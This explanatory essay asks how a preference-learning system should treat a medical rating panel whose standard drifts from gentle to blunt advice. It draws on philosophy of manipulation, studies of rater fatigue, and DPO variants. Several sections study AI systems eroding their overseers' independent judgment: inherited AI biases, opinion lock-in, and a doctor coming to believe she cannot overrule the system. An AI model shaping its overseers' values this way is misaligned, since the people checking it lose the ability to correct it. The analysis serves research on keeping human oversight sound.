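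*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) argues that endorsement can't produce a change in values, because people can approve of a value only from the standpoint of values they already have. Someone might conclude from her other commitments that she ought to care about politics, but she would still have to work at coming to care.

A doctor could aspire to a better standard in this way. If she suspects that her gentle phrasing protects her own feelings more than her patients', she might sit in on franker consultations and ask the patients about them afterwards. Getting used to bluntness on a screen would not count as aspiration, because an aspirant tries to acquire a specific value instead of waiting for one to influence her.

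The theory is less useful for deciding whether bluntness is an improvement. Callard told Marshall that people can't become bad by aspiring, because aspiration is a kind of learning and nobody can learn what isn't true. If blunt advice is worse, the doctor was sincerely mistaken rather than aspiring, however hard she worked. The company would therefore have to know which standard is better before it could call the change aspiration.

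### Values implanted overnight

Frankfurt ignores history in judging moral responsibility too, provided that people wholeheartedly endorse their desires and the desires fit the rest of their psychology. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) rejects this view, largely because of thought experiments about manipulation.

Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* quotes a case of manipulation. Sally was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked on her character and became one of the kindest people on Earth. One night, a team of psychologists erases her kind values and implants new ones, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep, the psychologists restore her old values. Sally satisfies Frankfurt's conditions for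 responsibility, yet Mele judges that she isn't responsible for the killing. In some experiments with similar cases, most participants seem to agree.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, takes the other side. The paper discusses a case in which manipulators turn a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it is reasonable to blame Beth if she then injures somebody out of malice, because blame responds to the ill will people show, wherever it came from.

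A learner doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because whether someone is responsible for acting on a standard is a separate question from whether the standard should guide anyone else. Even if Beth deserves blame, nobody would want an AI system to adopt her view of how to treat people.

These cases also differ from the panel's in ways that make them easier to judge. Mele proposes that people aren't responsible for an action if recent manipulation, without their consent, suddenly reversed long-standing values that had ruled out even wanting to do it. The proposal also requires that they were responsible for their old values and have nothing left of those values to help them resist. The panel moved towards bluntness over twelve weeks, and bluntness was never unthinkable to a doctor. So the proposal doesn't apply to the panel, but that doesn't show the change was legitimate, because a history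 may go wrong in other ways.

Metz (2025) points out in *Unlearning Agency* that manipulation in real life is usually slow, messy and possible to resist. Several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for surgical castration because they believed they had to leave human desires behind. A psychiatrist who examined one of them described his wish as "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic", but the cult had trained its members to stop seeing themselves as able to make their own decisions.

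Metz can identify this damage whether or not the cult's beliefs were false. A company could look for milder damage of this kind among the members of its panel. If a doctor has come to believe that she isn't competent to overrule the system, she has been damaged as an overseer, even if the system is right about bluntness.

### What the doctor would think if he knew

Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that people are autonomous with respect to a trait only if they wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Alienation means wanting to reject the trait and resist it as if it were an outside force, so mixed feelings aren't enough. Christman imagines a devoted revolutionary who recovers a suppressed memory and discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If the discovery would make her disavow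 the cause, her autonomy is in doubt. By contrast, a person may think his parents were too strict and still accept the character he developed as a result.

The company could try this with the doctor who got used to bluntness. It would tell him that he had seen no new evidence and that similar doctors who graded other answers hadn't changed their standards, then ask whether he wanted to keep his new one. His approval would mean more than an ordinary endorsement because he would know what had probably caused the change.

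The result may depend on exactly what the doctor is asked to accept. Under an earlier version of the test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person fails if they resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted if they had paid attention to it. The doctor might well fail this version, because he might have resisted being worn down if he had noticed it in week 5. He would still pass the later version if, looking back, he decided that he used to be squeamish and is better off now.

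In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, objected that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. People who never examine their lives can meet it, and others may end up judging on their behalf. The company can avoid both problems by showing the doctor his history and asking him.

The same influence may have shaped his answer, and that problem is harder to avoid. Asking him to reflect on the answer raises the same problem again, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the threat of an infinite regress. Christman stops the regress by excluding reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left little chance to ask questions. Somebody then has to decide whether months of reading blunt answers count as a distorting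 influence.

### All standards have outside causes

The panel's original gentleness had outside causes too. The doctors learned it from parents, teachers and senior colleagues, mostly without choosing to. If outside causes disqualify a standard, they disqualify the week 1 standard as well as the week 12 one, and the learner has no standard left to follow.

One reply is that a change can be a person's own work even when others help bring it about. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers transform people, but says they typically can't do so unless the person takes part. A medical student who practises breaking bad news and asks why her teacher paused where he did is doing some of the work herself.

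Mele offers a different reply, which also covers people who did little to form their own character. It requires only that a certain kind of history be absent, so nobody has to have created their own character from nothing. The cases of sudden reversal involve overwriting a character that somebody had already built. Mele separates these from cases in which someone designed a person's character from the start. A child's upbringing is closer to the second kind because there is no adult character to overwrite.

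These replies let us keep treating ordinary upbringing as a legitimate source of standards, but they also mean that fewer changes can be ruled out by their origin. The company can no longer reject a change simply because something outside the doctors caused it. It needs to say which outside causes are unacceptable, and why the system's influence is more like the cult's than the teacher's.

### Bad origins and true conclusions

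A standard may be right even if people came to hold it for bad reasons. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns she took the pill loses her justification for the belief, but she hasn't learned that it is false.

The same is true of the doctor who got used to bluntness. If other evidence made it 40% likely that blunt advice is better, learning why he changed leaves the figure at 40%, so his history isn't evidence for gentleness. If the doctors were gentle in week 1 only out of habit, their earlier agreement wasn't evidence either, and the company should look at what happens to patients instead.

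Arguments from origin can also undermine far too much. In an evolutionary debunking argument, the premises are that natural selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and the conclusion is that our values are unjustified. Local versions target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or a preference for our own species, while global versions target all values in a domain such as morality. Dale and Saad consider the global versions arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to overhaul most of what we believe.

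An argument against one value can spread to others. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system trained to accept that prejudice against other species is unjustified because it stems from tribal feelings. The system might then discard other beliefs with the same source, including justified ones about the importance of friends and family. A learner that discounts standards with suspicious origins could make a similar mistake. It might first ignore approval that doctors gave because of invented statistics, then ignore their compassion because they acquired it in childhood.

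The company can limit this risk by asking whether an explanation casts more doubt on one standard than on the other. If evolution undermines every human value, it undermines gentleness and bluntness equally and gives no reason to choose between them. The invented statistics, however, explain only the new standard, and they would have had the same effect whether or not bluntness was better. The company must also investigate the old standard as thoroughly as the new one, because almost any change will look suspicious if nobody asks where the previous view came from.

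### When good and bad causes mix

A judge may be tired and also meet a good argument. Suppose the company assigns doctors at random to grade either rested or tired, and gives half of each group a sound study of blunt advice for heavy drinkers. They approve the following shares of blunt answers:

| | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 60% | 65% |
| Tired | 65% | 80% |

Tiredness alone adds 5 points and the study alone adds 5, but together they add 20, so 10 points come from the combination. Perhaps rested doctors notice that the study covers only heavy drinkers, while tired ones apply it to everybody. We could not use any record of a single tired doctor who read the study to divide her change into a good part and a bad part.

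The company doesn't need to divide it if it can agree on which conditions produce the best judgments. Most people would trust rested doctors who have read the study, so the learner should aim for 65%. But if we replace "tired" with "used to bluntness", people would disagree about which row to use. Doctors who are used to bluntness may weigh the study more calmly, or they may have lost their sense of how a frightened patient would react.

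What sustains a change can also differ from what started it. A doctor may get used to bluntness in week 5, then read convincing data in week 9 that would keep her at the new standard even after a long break from the system. Her change began badly but now has a good basis. *Beyond History* allows for such cases by following Mele's view that full autonomy depends both on how people first developed their attitudes and on how they continue to hold them. The company therefore needs to know what supports the doctor's standard today as well as what started the change.

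### What a provenance record would hold

Nobody can reconstruct most of this history from the grades, so the company has to collect it as the panel works. A useful record would have dated entries of at least five kinds.

| What to record | Example for one doctor | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time | A sentence written with the grade, before seeing colleagues' grades | Whether new reasons appeared along with the new grades |
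| New facts learned | Opened the study of heavy drinkers in week 9 | Whether the evidence came before the change |
| Guidance received | A memo in week 6 asking for clearer warnings, with its author's name | Whether somebody decided on the new standard |
| Hours worked | Six hours and 140 answers without a break | Whether approval rises with tiredness |
| Material seen | The answers themselves, in order, and the version of the system that wrote them | Whether exposure to bluntness came first |

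Dates are useful because a cause can't come after its effect. Suppose approval rose from 60% to 72% by week 8 and later reached 80%, and the panel first saw the follow-up data in week 9. The data can't have caused the first 12 points of the rise. They may have caused the last 8, but the order of events can't prove it. That takes a comparison with similar doctors who didn't see the data.

Writing reasons takes time, so the company could request them for a random sample of answers. If the panel grades 200 blunt answers a week, one reason for every 20 answers gives 120 reasons over twelve weeks. The sample should include answers that the panel grades as it always did, because doctors may find it easier not to change their grades if only changes require a reason.

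### Reasons people make up afterwards

A doctor who explains her grade may be wrong about why she gave it. Christman reviews evidence that people often misidentify their own motives. They tend to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures, and to accept ideas that fit their picture of themselves. A doctor who sees herself as guided by evidence will probably prefer "I was persuaded by the data" to "I got used to it". If she writes the reason down immediately, she is less likely to misremember it later, but she could still have invented it on the spot.

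A stated reason is still useful because the company can test it. If the study of heavy drinkers persuaded her, her approval should rise mainly for blunt advice about drinking. If it rises just as much for blunt remarks about a harmless rash, the study is at best part of the explanation. The company can also ask whether she would go back to her old standard if the study turned out to be wrong. Her answer is only a prediction about herself, but the company can check it against her next grades if researchers withdraw the study.

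The reason a doctor gives for changing her standard is unreliable evidence of what caused the change, but anyone can check it as an argument for the new standard, and it may be a good argument even if she thought of it later. Christman draws a related distinction between people's authority as the best judges of what is in their own minds and their authority to speak for their own commitments. A doctor might lack the first but keep the second, because she can tell the company what standard she is now prepared to defend without knowing how she came to hold it.

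If the learner follows only changes that come with reasons in the record, training will also favour answers that give doctors reasons to write down. The company should compare the recorded reasons with the answers the doctors had recently read. A close match would suggest that the system supplied the reason, though the reason could still be sound.

### Which cases a history can decide

How a change came about sometimes leaves little doubt about whether the learner should follow it. The learner shouldn't follow a change that happened because a software update swapped the "approve" and "reject" buttons, or because the doctors believed invented statistics. Nor should it follow approval that rises every afternoon and falls back every morning when the doctors have learned nothing new. But if rested doctors checked sound data, changed only the grades the data bear on, and said what would make them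 change back, the learner has good reason to follow them, though the data could still turn out to be misleading.

Knowing how the change came about settles these cases because people already agree about the causes. Hardly anyone thinks invented statistics are a good basis for a medical opinion. Familiarity is different, because it can cure a doctor's squeamishness or dull her sympathy, and the record of what she saw will be the same either way. Emotion raises a similar problem. Suppose a doctor changes her standard after meeting a man who stopped drinking because of a blunt warning. The meeting may have taught her something she couldn't learn from statistics, or it may have led her to give one patient too much weight. To decide which, the company needs a view about how emotion should affect medical judgment.

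Guidance also raises a question about authority. The company's lawyers might ask the panel to reward blunt warnings because they reduce the risk of lawsuits. If the doctors understand the request, agree to it openly and can object at any time, the process meets both of Ammann's conditions. But the new standard may serve the company better than it serves patients. Whether the learner should follow it depends on who is entitled to set the standard for medical advice, and on whose behalf.

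## Does it settle the matter whether the change can be undone?

People can disagree about how familiarity affected the doctors even when they have a full record of how the preference for bluntness developed. Testing whether the change can be undone may seem to avoid this disagreement. If approval of blunt answers falls back to 60% after a holiday, tiredness probably caused the rise. And if the doctors can return to their old standard whenever they like, accepting the new one seems to carry little risk.

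These are separate claims, although *reversibility* is a natural word for both. The holiday tests what sustains a change, since a change that fades once its cause is removed depended on that cause. The freedom to return makes a change safer to accept, wherever it came from. A change can have either property without the other. Tiredness fades after a good sleep, although nobody can simply decide to stop being tired, and a hospital can repeal a written rule that would never fade by itself.

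### Resting the judges

To test for tiredness, a company needs to have some judges rest while others keep working, and measure both groups before and after. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, did this with 266 students who watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds. The students pressed a key when the oval appeared 25 mm from the centre, but not when it was 20 mm away. After nearly two minutes, a randomly chosen group rested for 106 seconds, another searched for letters, and the remaining students carried on. Everyone then did the oval task again. The table gives their sensitivity, which measures how well they told the two positions apart (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

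| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Responses slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Compared with the students who carried on, the benefit of rest is 0.016 + 0.025 = 0.041, more than twice the rested group's own improvement. Rest also reduced the slowing of responses but did not remove it.

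Grading shows a similar pattern. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters of a spoken English test under four shift patterns, using 5,446 answers with agreed correct scores. Raters on shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate and consistent on average, and the best pattern was six hours split into three two-hour sessions. But according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, performance does not always decline. A decline may also be easier to see in groups than in individuals, so one doctor's recovery after a weekend is weak evidence.

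These studies measured how well people told right from wrong answers, whereas the panel's approval rate could rise without any loss of that ability. The company should therefore also measure approval of a stored set of blunt answers. It needs an extra group as well, because a holiday takes away both the work and the system's answers. Suppose approval of the stored answers is 80% in week 12, and the company randomly assigns the doctors to spend week 13 in different ways:

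| Week 13 | Approval of stored answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Grade the system's answers as usual | 80% |
| Grade as many answers by human doctors | 75% |
| Grade nothing | 66% |

A week without the system's answers lowers approval by 5 points, and stopping work lowers it by another 9. The remaining 6 points of the rise from 60% could reflect a genuine revision of standards, or a habit that takes longer than a week to fade. If a habit's effect halves every four weeks, one week removes only 16% of it, so a 10-point effect would shrink by 1.6 points and look permanent.

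Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022) note in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* that rest can harm performance instead of helping it when a break is too long, partly because people forget how to do the task. The company can learn more by testing after several intervals, since tiredness should lift within days while forgetting gets worse with time.

Refresher training would spoil the test. If the company prepares its returning doctors with week 1 answers and grades, it will teach them the week 1 standard, and their approval rate may fall towards 60% for that reason alone. Testing organisations often have raters practise on essays with known scores, and *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, a study of 46 raters, found that this practice influenced scoring for at least three days.

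### Four ways a test can turn out

Whether a change fades doesn't settle whether the learner should follow it, because all four combinations are possible:

| | Fades when the cause goes | Persists |
|---|---|---|
| The learner should not follow it | Tiredness | A habit or a manipulated belief |
| The learner should follow it | Sound learning that people forget | Learning to notice a flaw |

A bad influence can persist after its source has gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to judge whether pictures of fictitious tissue samples had more dark or light cells. Some received advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells. They misjudged 35% of these samples with the advice and 18% after it stopped. People who had never received it misjudged 5%. In another experiment, the error rate fell only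 from 37% to 33% after the advice stopped. Most participants in both experiments had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

The AI caused the errors that remained as well as the ones that disappeared. A company that looked only at what changed when the advice was removed would have underestimated the AI's influence, badly so in the later experiment. To see this, it would need a comparison with people who had never received the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, again found only a partial recovery, from 29% to 19%, among students who had received no warning about errors. These tests began as soon as the advice stopped, so they can't show how long the errors last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the changes were still there after two weeks, but the researchers don't know whether they would last for months.

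A cause can also create other causes that remain after it is removed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect. According to PsyPost (2026), the researchers think this is because of the accounts people had newly followed. Similarly, a doctor who had subscribed to a newsletter that the system cited would keep receiving it after the company withdrew the system.

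Sound learning can be just as hard to undo. Suppose a doctor notices that many gentle answers never tell the patient to stop drinking. After six months away from the panel, she would still notice the omission, so her approval of blunt answers would stay at 80%, as it would if she had merely got used to them.

Other sound learning fades. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* that raters of essays for an American graduate admissions test were less accurate the more days they had spent away from scoring. A doctor who learned from the follow-up data that blunt advice helps heavy drinkers could forget the details during a long leave and go back to her old caution. The company would see her approval of blunt advice fall and might conclude that she had approved of it only because she was tired. A benefit may also depend on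 still having the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that their accuracy with an AI's help did not carry over to items they judged alone.

Persistence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be legitimate. A single cause may also have some effects that last and others that fade. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), an experiment with 61 students, those who used the chatbot had more creative ideas, but their ideas became more alike. When they worked without it on the 7th and 30th days, their creativity was back to where it had started, but their ideas were still more alike.

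Withdrawing an AI system also doesn't simply return people to where they began. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 1,222 people, those who lost access to an AI after 10–15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people assigned to give up AI for a time were still using it less, and were less lonely, two weeks after they were free to resume. If a panel's grades change when the company withdraws its system, the withdrawal itself may have caused some of the change.

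### The value of being able to go back

The safeguard doesn't require anyone to know what caused the change. It relies on *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a company thinks the new standard has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, adopting it brings a gain of 10 points a week over the old one. If it is wrong, adopting it costs 20 points a week. Over 50 weeks, the company can expect the following:

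| What the company does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old standard for good | 0 |
| Adopts the new standard for good | −100 |
| Adopts it, learns the truth after 5 weeks and goes back if it is wrong | 260 |
| Keeps the old standard, learns the truth after 5 weeks and changes if the new one is right | 270 |
| Does the same, but takes 15 weeks to learn the truth | 210 |

The new standard is well worth trying if the company can go back, but it isn't worth adopting permanently. In the third row, the company expects to gain 0.6 × 10 × 50 = 300 points if the standard is right and to lose 0.4 × 20 × 5 = 40 if it is wrong.

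That calculation assumes that somebody will recognise a mistake. If the doctors judge the trial by the new standard itself, they may be content with it whether or not it is a mistake. Let q be the probability that the company discovers a mistake by week 5, and suppose that otherwise it never does. The trial is then worth −100 + 360q, so it beats the old standard only if q is above about 28%. A panel whose standard has eroded, and that nobody checks, could be free to return to its old standard but never see a reason to. Being able to return is worth more when the evidence comes from something other than the panel's own judgement, such as patients' health.

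What the company can undo also matters. It can restore last month's version of the system and retrain on the old grades, but that won't bring back a patient who stopped seeing doctors after a harsh answer. A doctor who has learned to notice a flaw also can't choose to believe in her old rule again, even if she agrees to apply it.

### What waiting costs

Keeping the old standard can harm patients, though people often treat it as the way to keep options open because it seems to leave everything as it was. If the revision was sound, each week of delay withholds better advice from patients. In the table, waiting is slightly better than a trial if learning the truth takes five weeks, but worse if it takes more than about six and a half.

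Ammann, who judged legitimacy partly by whether people can still change course during the process, argues that blocking a legitimate change can also wrong the people who would have made it. A society that arbitrarily stopped its members from developing new values would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives, even if their present values were good. The argument is weaker for the doctors because they are grading answers for other people.

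Ammann's account of how blocking happens matters more for the panel. It builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people focus on an explicit measure until they stop noticing what it leaves out. A school that tracks grade averages may stop noticing whether its students are curious. An AI that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria will filter out the unusual candidates who might have changed what the firm looks for. Ammann accepts that explicit measures are useful and that they don't always have this effect.

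A learner that holds to the week 1 standard could do the same to the doctors. It would write mostly gentle answers, so they would rarely see a good blunt one and would have less chance to discover that they preferred it. The delay would remove some of the evidence the company was waiting for. If the doctors still approved of gentleness a year later, the company might take this as proof that it had been right to wait.

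### Why should the earlier standard win?

Reverting to the earlier standard when in doubt favors it without good reason. The week 1 panel may have been squeamish, and its grades came first only because the company started recording them that week.

People tend to favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord call this kind of preference *status quo bias* when it is unjustified.

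Their test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks an increase and a decrease would both be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels are not the best among those nearby, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias.

Bostrom and Ord were writing about enhancing human intelligence, but the test also suits the panel. Suppose a manager objects to approving 80% of blunt answers instead of 60%. Would 40% be better? If the manager says no, there are several good ways to defend 60%, which correspond to answers that Bostrom and Ord discuss:

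- **Adaptation.** The doctors may have settled on 60% after years of seeing how patients react. This is a weak defence if they rarely find out what happens to patients after a consultation.
- **Transition costs.** Patients and staff may be used to the present tone. Such costs occur once, while the benefits of a better standard continue.
- **Risk.** Too much bluntness may drive patients away for good, while too little may only delay their recovery. The manager also has to count the people who would have stopped drinking if someone had been frank with them.

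Having used a standard in week 1 does not justify it. The test also works in the other direction, because the doctors' status quo by week 12 is 80%. If they reject both 60% and 95%, they have to explain why the 80% they drifted to is right.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to take costs and risks into account. To apply it to the panel, imagine that a hospital installs a program that softens every answer before patients read it. To keep the advice as frank as before, the doctors raise their approval rate for blunt drafts from 60% to 80%. Years later the hospital removes the program, so patients will get blunter advice than they ever did unless the doctors go back to 60%. Someone who would leave the doctors at 80% has a reason to accept that standard today, even though no such program exists, while someone who would tell them to go back appears to value gentleness for more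 than its familiarity. Bostrom and Ord accept that the status quo can pass the test. For example, they think there may be no point in making everybody four inches taller, because buildings and clothes suit people's present height.

Passing or failing the test gives little evidence about which way to move the standard. If 60% is unlikely to be exactly right, the best level could be higher or lower, and a change caused by tiredness doesn't depend on which. Even a move in the right direction can go too far. If the best level is 67%, the old standard of 60% is 7 points away from it and the new standard of 80% is 13. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for large changes.

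### When a system repeats people's judgments back to them

A learner can make a standard harder to undo by teaching people what it learned from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses *lock-in* for a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and alternatives dwindle. In the paper's model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which the people use to update their own beliefs.

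The trouble is that people treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero, because early errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. At 1.1, an early measurement counts about 117 times as much after 50 trips, while at 0.9 it has almost no weight left. With 100 people, the number is above 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. With a panel of ten doctors, both would have to exceed about 0.32.

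The doctors could make the same mistake. By week 12, the system has learned bluntness from their grades, so a doctor who mistakes its confident, blunt answers for an independent second opinion is partly agreeing with herself. Telling her where the system's style came from might reduce λ₂.

The theorem depends on people never correcting for this double counting. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions can counteract lock-in, and that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. The model also assumes there is a true value to find. There is one for the effect of blunt advice on drinking, but perhaps not for how much distress is acceptable.

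Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on a controversial topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their views. On all four topics they tried, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the copies had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulations don't show that the final opinions would have been hard to change.

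The evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, which is what they would expect if models trained on newer human data were feeding people's ideas back to them. For the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

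Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less variety is also far from lock-in, since people who write about fewer ideas this month may write about more next month. To test for lock-in directly, researchers would have to give people good evidence against a belief that the system's answers also express, then see whether those who had used the system more were slower to change their minds.

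The loop in the model strengthens whichever opinion gets an early lead. If the company had kept its system at the week 1 standard, the doctors would have seen gentle answers every week that seemed to confirm that standard, and it would have been harder for the follow-up data to change their minds.

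## What should a learner do while the cause is unknown?

The company's system has to write answers this week, even if nobody has found out why the doctors' grades changed. It can follow the new grades or keep following the old ones. The better choice depends on how likely each cause is and how bad each mistake would be.

In the earlier example of 1,000 rounds, a learner that followed the raters' new preference after 25 rounds lost 10 points if the change was a revision and 190 if it was error. One that never switched lost 200 or nothing. If p is the probability of revision, the expected losses are:

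- following: 10p + 190(1 − p) = 190 − 180p
- holding: 200p

These are equal when p is 0.5, so following is better only if revision is more likely than error.

The threshold moves if one mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose harsh answers drive frightened patients away for good, so that following an error loses 570 points, three times as many as before. Following then loses 570 − 560p on average, which is less than 200p only if p is above 0.75. If a missed revision does three times as much harm instead, because people who would have stopped drinking continue, the threshold falls to 0.25. Two managers who agree on every fact about the panel may therefore choose differently if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

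A cautious company might switch after 250 rounds, which loses 100 points in either case. This limits the worst-case loss but ignores whatever the company knows about the cause. If p is 0.8, following at once loses only 46 points on average.

### What an audit is worth

An audit is any investigation that helps to show which cause is at work, such as a test with rested doctors or a comparison with an unexposed panel. At even odds, its value is easy to calculate:

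| What the learner does | Loss if revision | Loss if error | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| Holds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Obeys a perfect audit | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Obeys an audit that is right 80% of the time | 48 | 38 | 43 |

A perfect audit cuts the expected loss from 100 to 5, so it is worth up to 95 points. With the less accurate audit in the last row, the learner wrongly holds in 20% of revisions, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 48, and wrongly follows 20% of errors, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 190 = 38. The overall expected loss is 43, so this audit is worth up to 57 points.

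These figures assume the result arrives within 25 rounds. If a perfect audit takes 100 rounds and the learner holds in the meantime, it loses 40 points instead of 10 when there has been a revision, and the audit's value falls to 80.

An audit is also worth less when the company already has a good idea of the answer. Suppose p is 0.9. If an audit that is right 80% of the time reports "error", p falls only to about 0.69, so the learner should follow anyway. Since neither result would change the decision, the company shouldn't pay anything for the audit. With the original losses, an audit of this accuracy is useful only if p starts between 0.2 and 0.8.

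The calculation also assumes that people agree on what would make the audit right. They may disagree if the cause turns out to be familiarity with bluntness.

### Giving recent grades more weight

Many available algorithms build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers labeled with the one a rater preferred. DPO usually assumes that the more one answer's reward exceeds the other's, the more likely a rater is to prefer it, and that the rewards don't change over time.

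*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) drops the second assumption. Its method multiplies the training loss on each comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8 and time is measured in weeks, a comparison made eleven weeks before the latest ones has about 9% of their weight. Applying the same weights to the panel's approval rate, which rose steadily from 60% to 80%, gives an average of about 74%. That is 6 points too low if the whole rise was a revision and 14 points too high if it was all error.

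Son and colleagues say their method assumes that present preferences are the right ones to learn, and its guarantee requires a limit on how much preferences can drift. They tested it by labelling data with one automatic judge and then another, so every change in the labels was a real change of target. They list new information, social influence and a change in who is being asked among the reasons preferences might shift. If a company replaces half its doctors, recency weighting will favour the newcomers' standard even though nobody has changed their mind.

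Other methods protect older preferences from newer ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, treats how heavily to weigh new data against "historical alignment anchors" as a design choice. It also raises the question of whether general safety constraints should outrank local updates. For instance, a company could let the system's tone follow the panel while keeping its rules on dangerous doses fixed.

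### Discounting likely errors

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, make the opposite assumption. Raters have one fixed true preference, and chance reverses each recorded comparison with a known probability ε, which is below one half. The method replaces the ordinary loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss on the correct labels, but the estimate is less precise. The bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels reversed at random. This factor is 1.25 if 10% of labels are reversed and 5 if 40% are.

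For the 1,000 rounds, this model gives an answer that is wrong on both readings. The raters preferred A 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second, which averages to 50%. If x is the true rate of preferring A, the recorded rate under the model is (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). This equals 50% only if x is also 50%, whatever the value of ε, so the estimate would be that the raters had no preference in either half. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by testing how well the model predicts labels held back from training, but that wouldn't help here because the held-back labels would contain the same drift.

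Later methods estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the features of each comparison to estimate the probability that its label was reversed. A company that understood how tiredness affects its graders could include hours worked among those features, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error model.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the learner trusts the label, at 0.5 it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses the label. The procedure fits an ordinary DPO model, lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and repeats. When the researchers reversed 10–30% of the labels used to train a language model, its results did not get worse as the share of reversed labels grew.

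The procedure relies on most labels being right. If the doctors revised their standard at the start of week 10, only a quarter of the twelve weeks' labels reflect the revision, and the learner may discount or reverse them as mistakes. If they revised it at the start of week 4, three quarters do, and the learner may "correct" the old ones. It would treat the labels the same way if the cause were fatigue. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every label and every weight leaves their objective unchanged. The learner treats the labels as generally right because it starts from the ordinary DPO model.

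These methods are also less reliable when two answers have similar rewards. If a label is as likely to have been reversed as not, even someone who knows the true rewards and sees only that label will misjudge whether it was reversed with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the two answers' rewards. That is about 5% if d is 3 and 50% if d is 0. An eroding standard mostly affects borderline answers, so the panel most needs these methods for the comparisons they handle worst.

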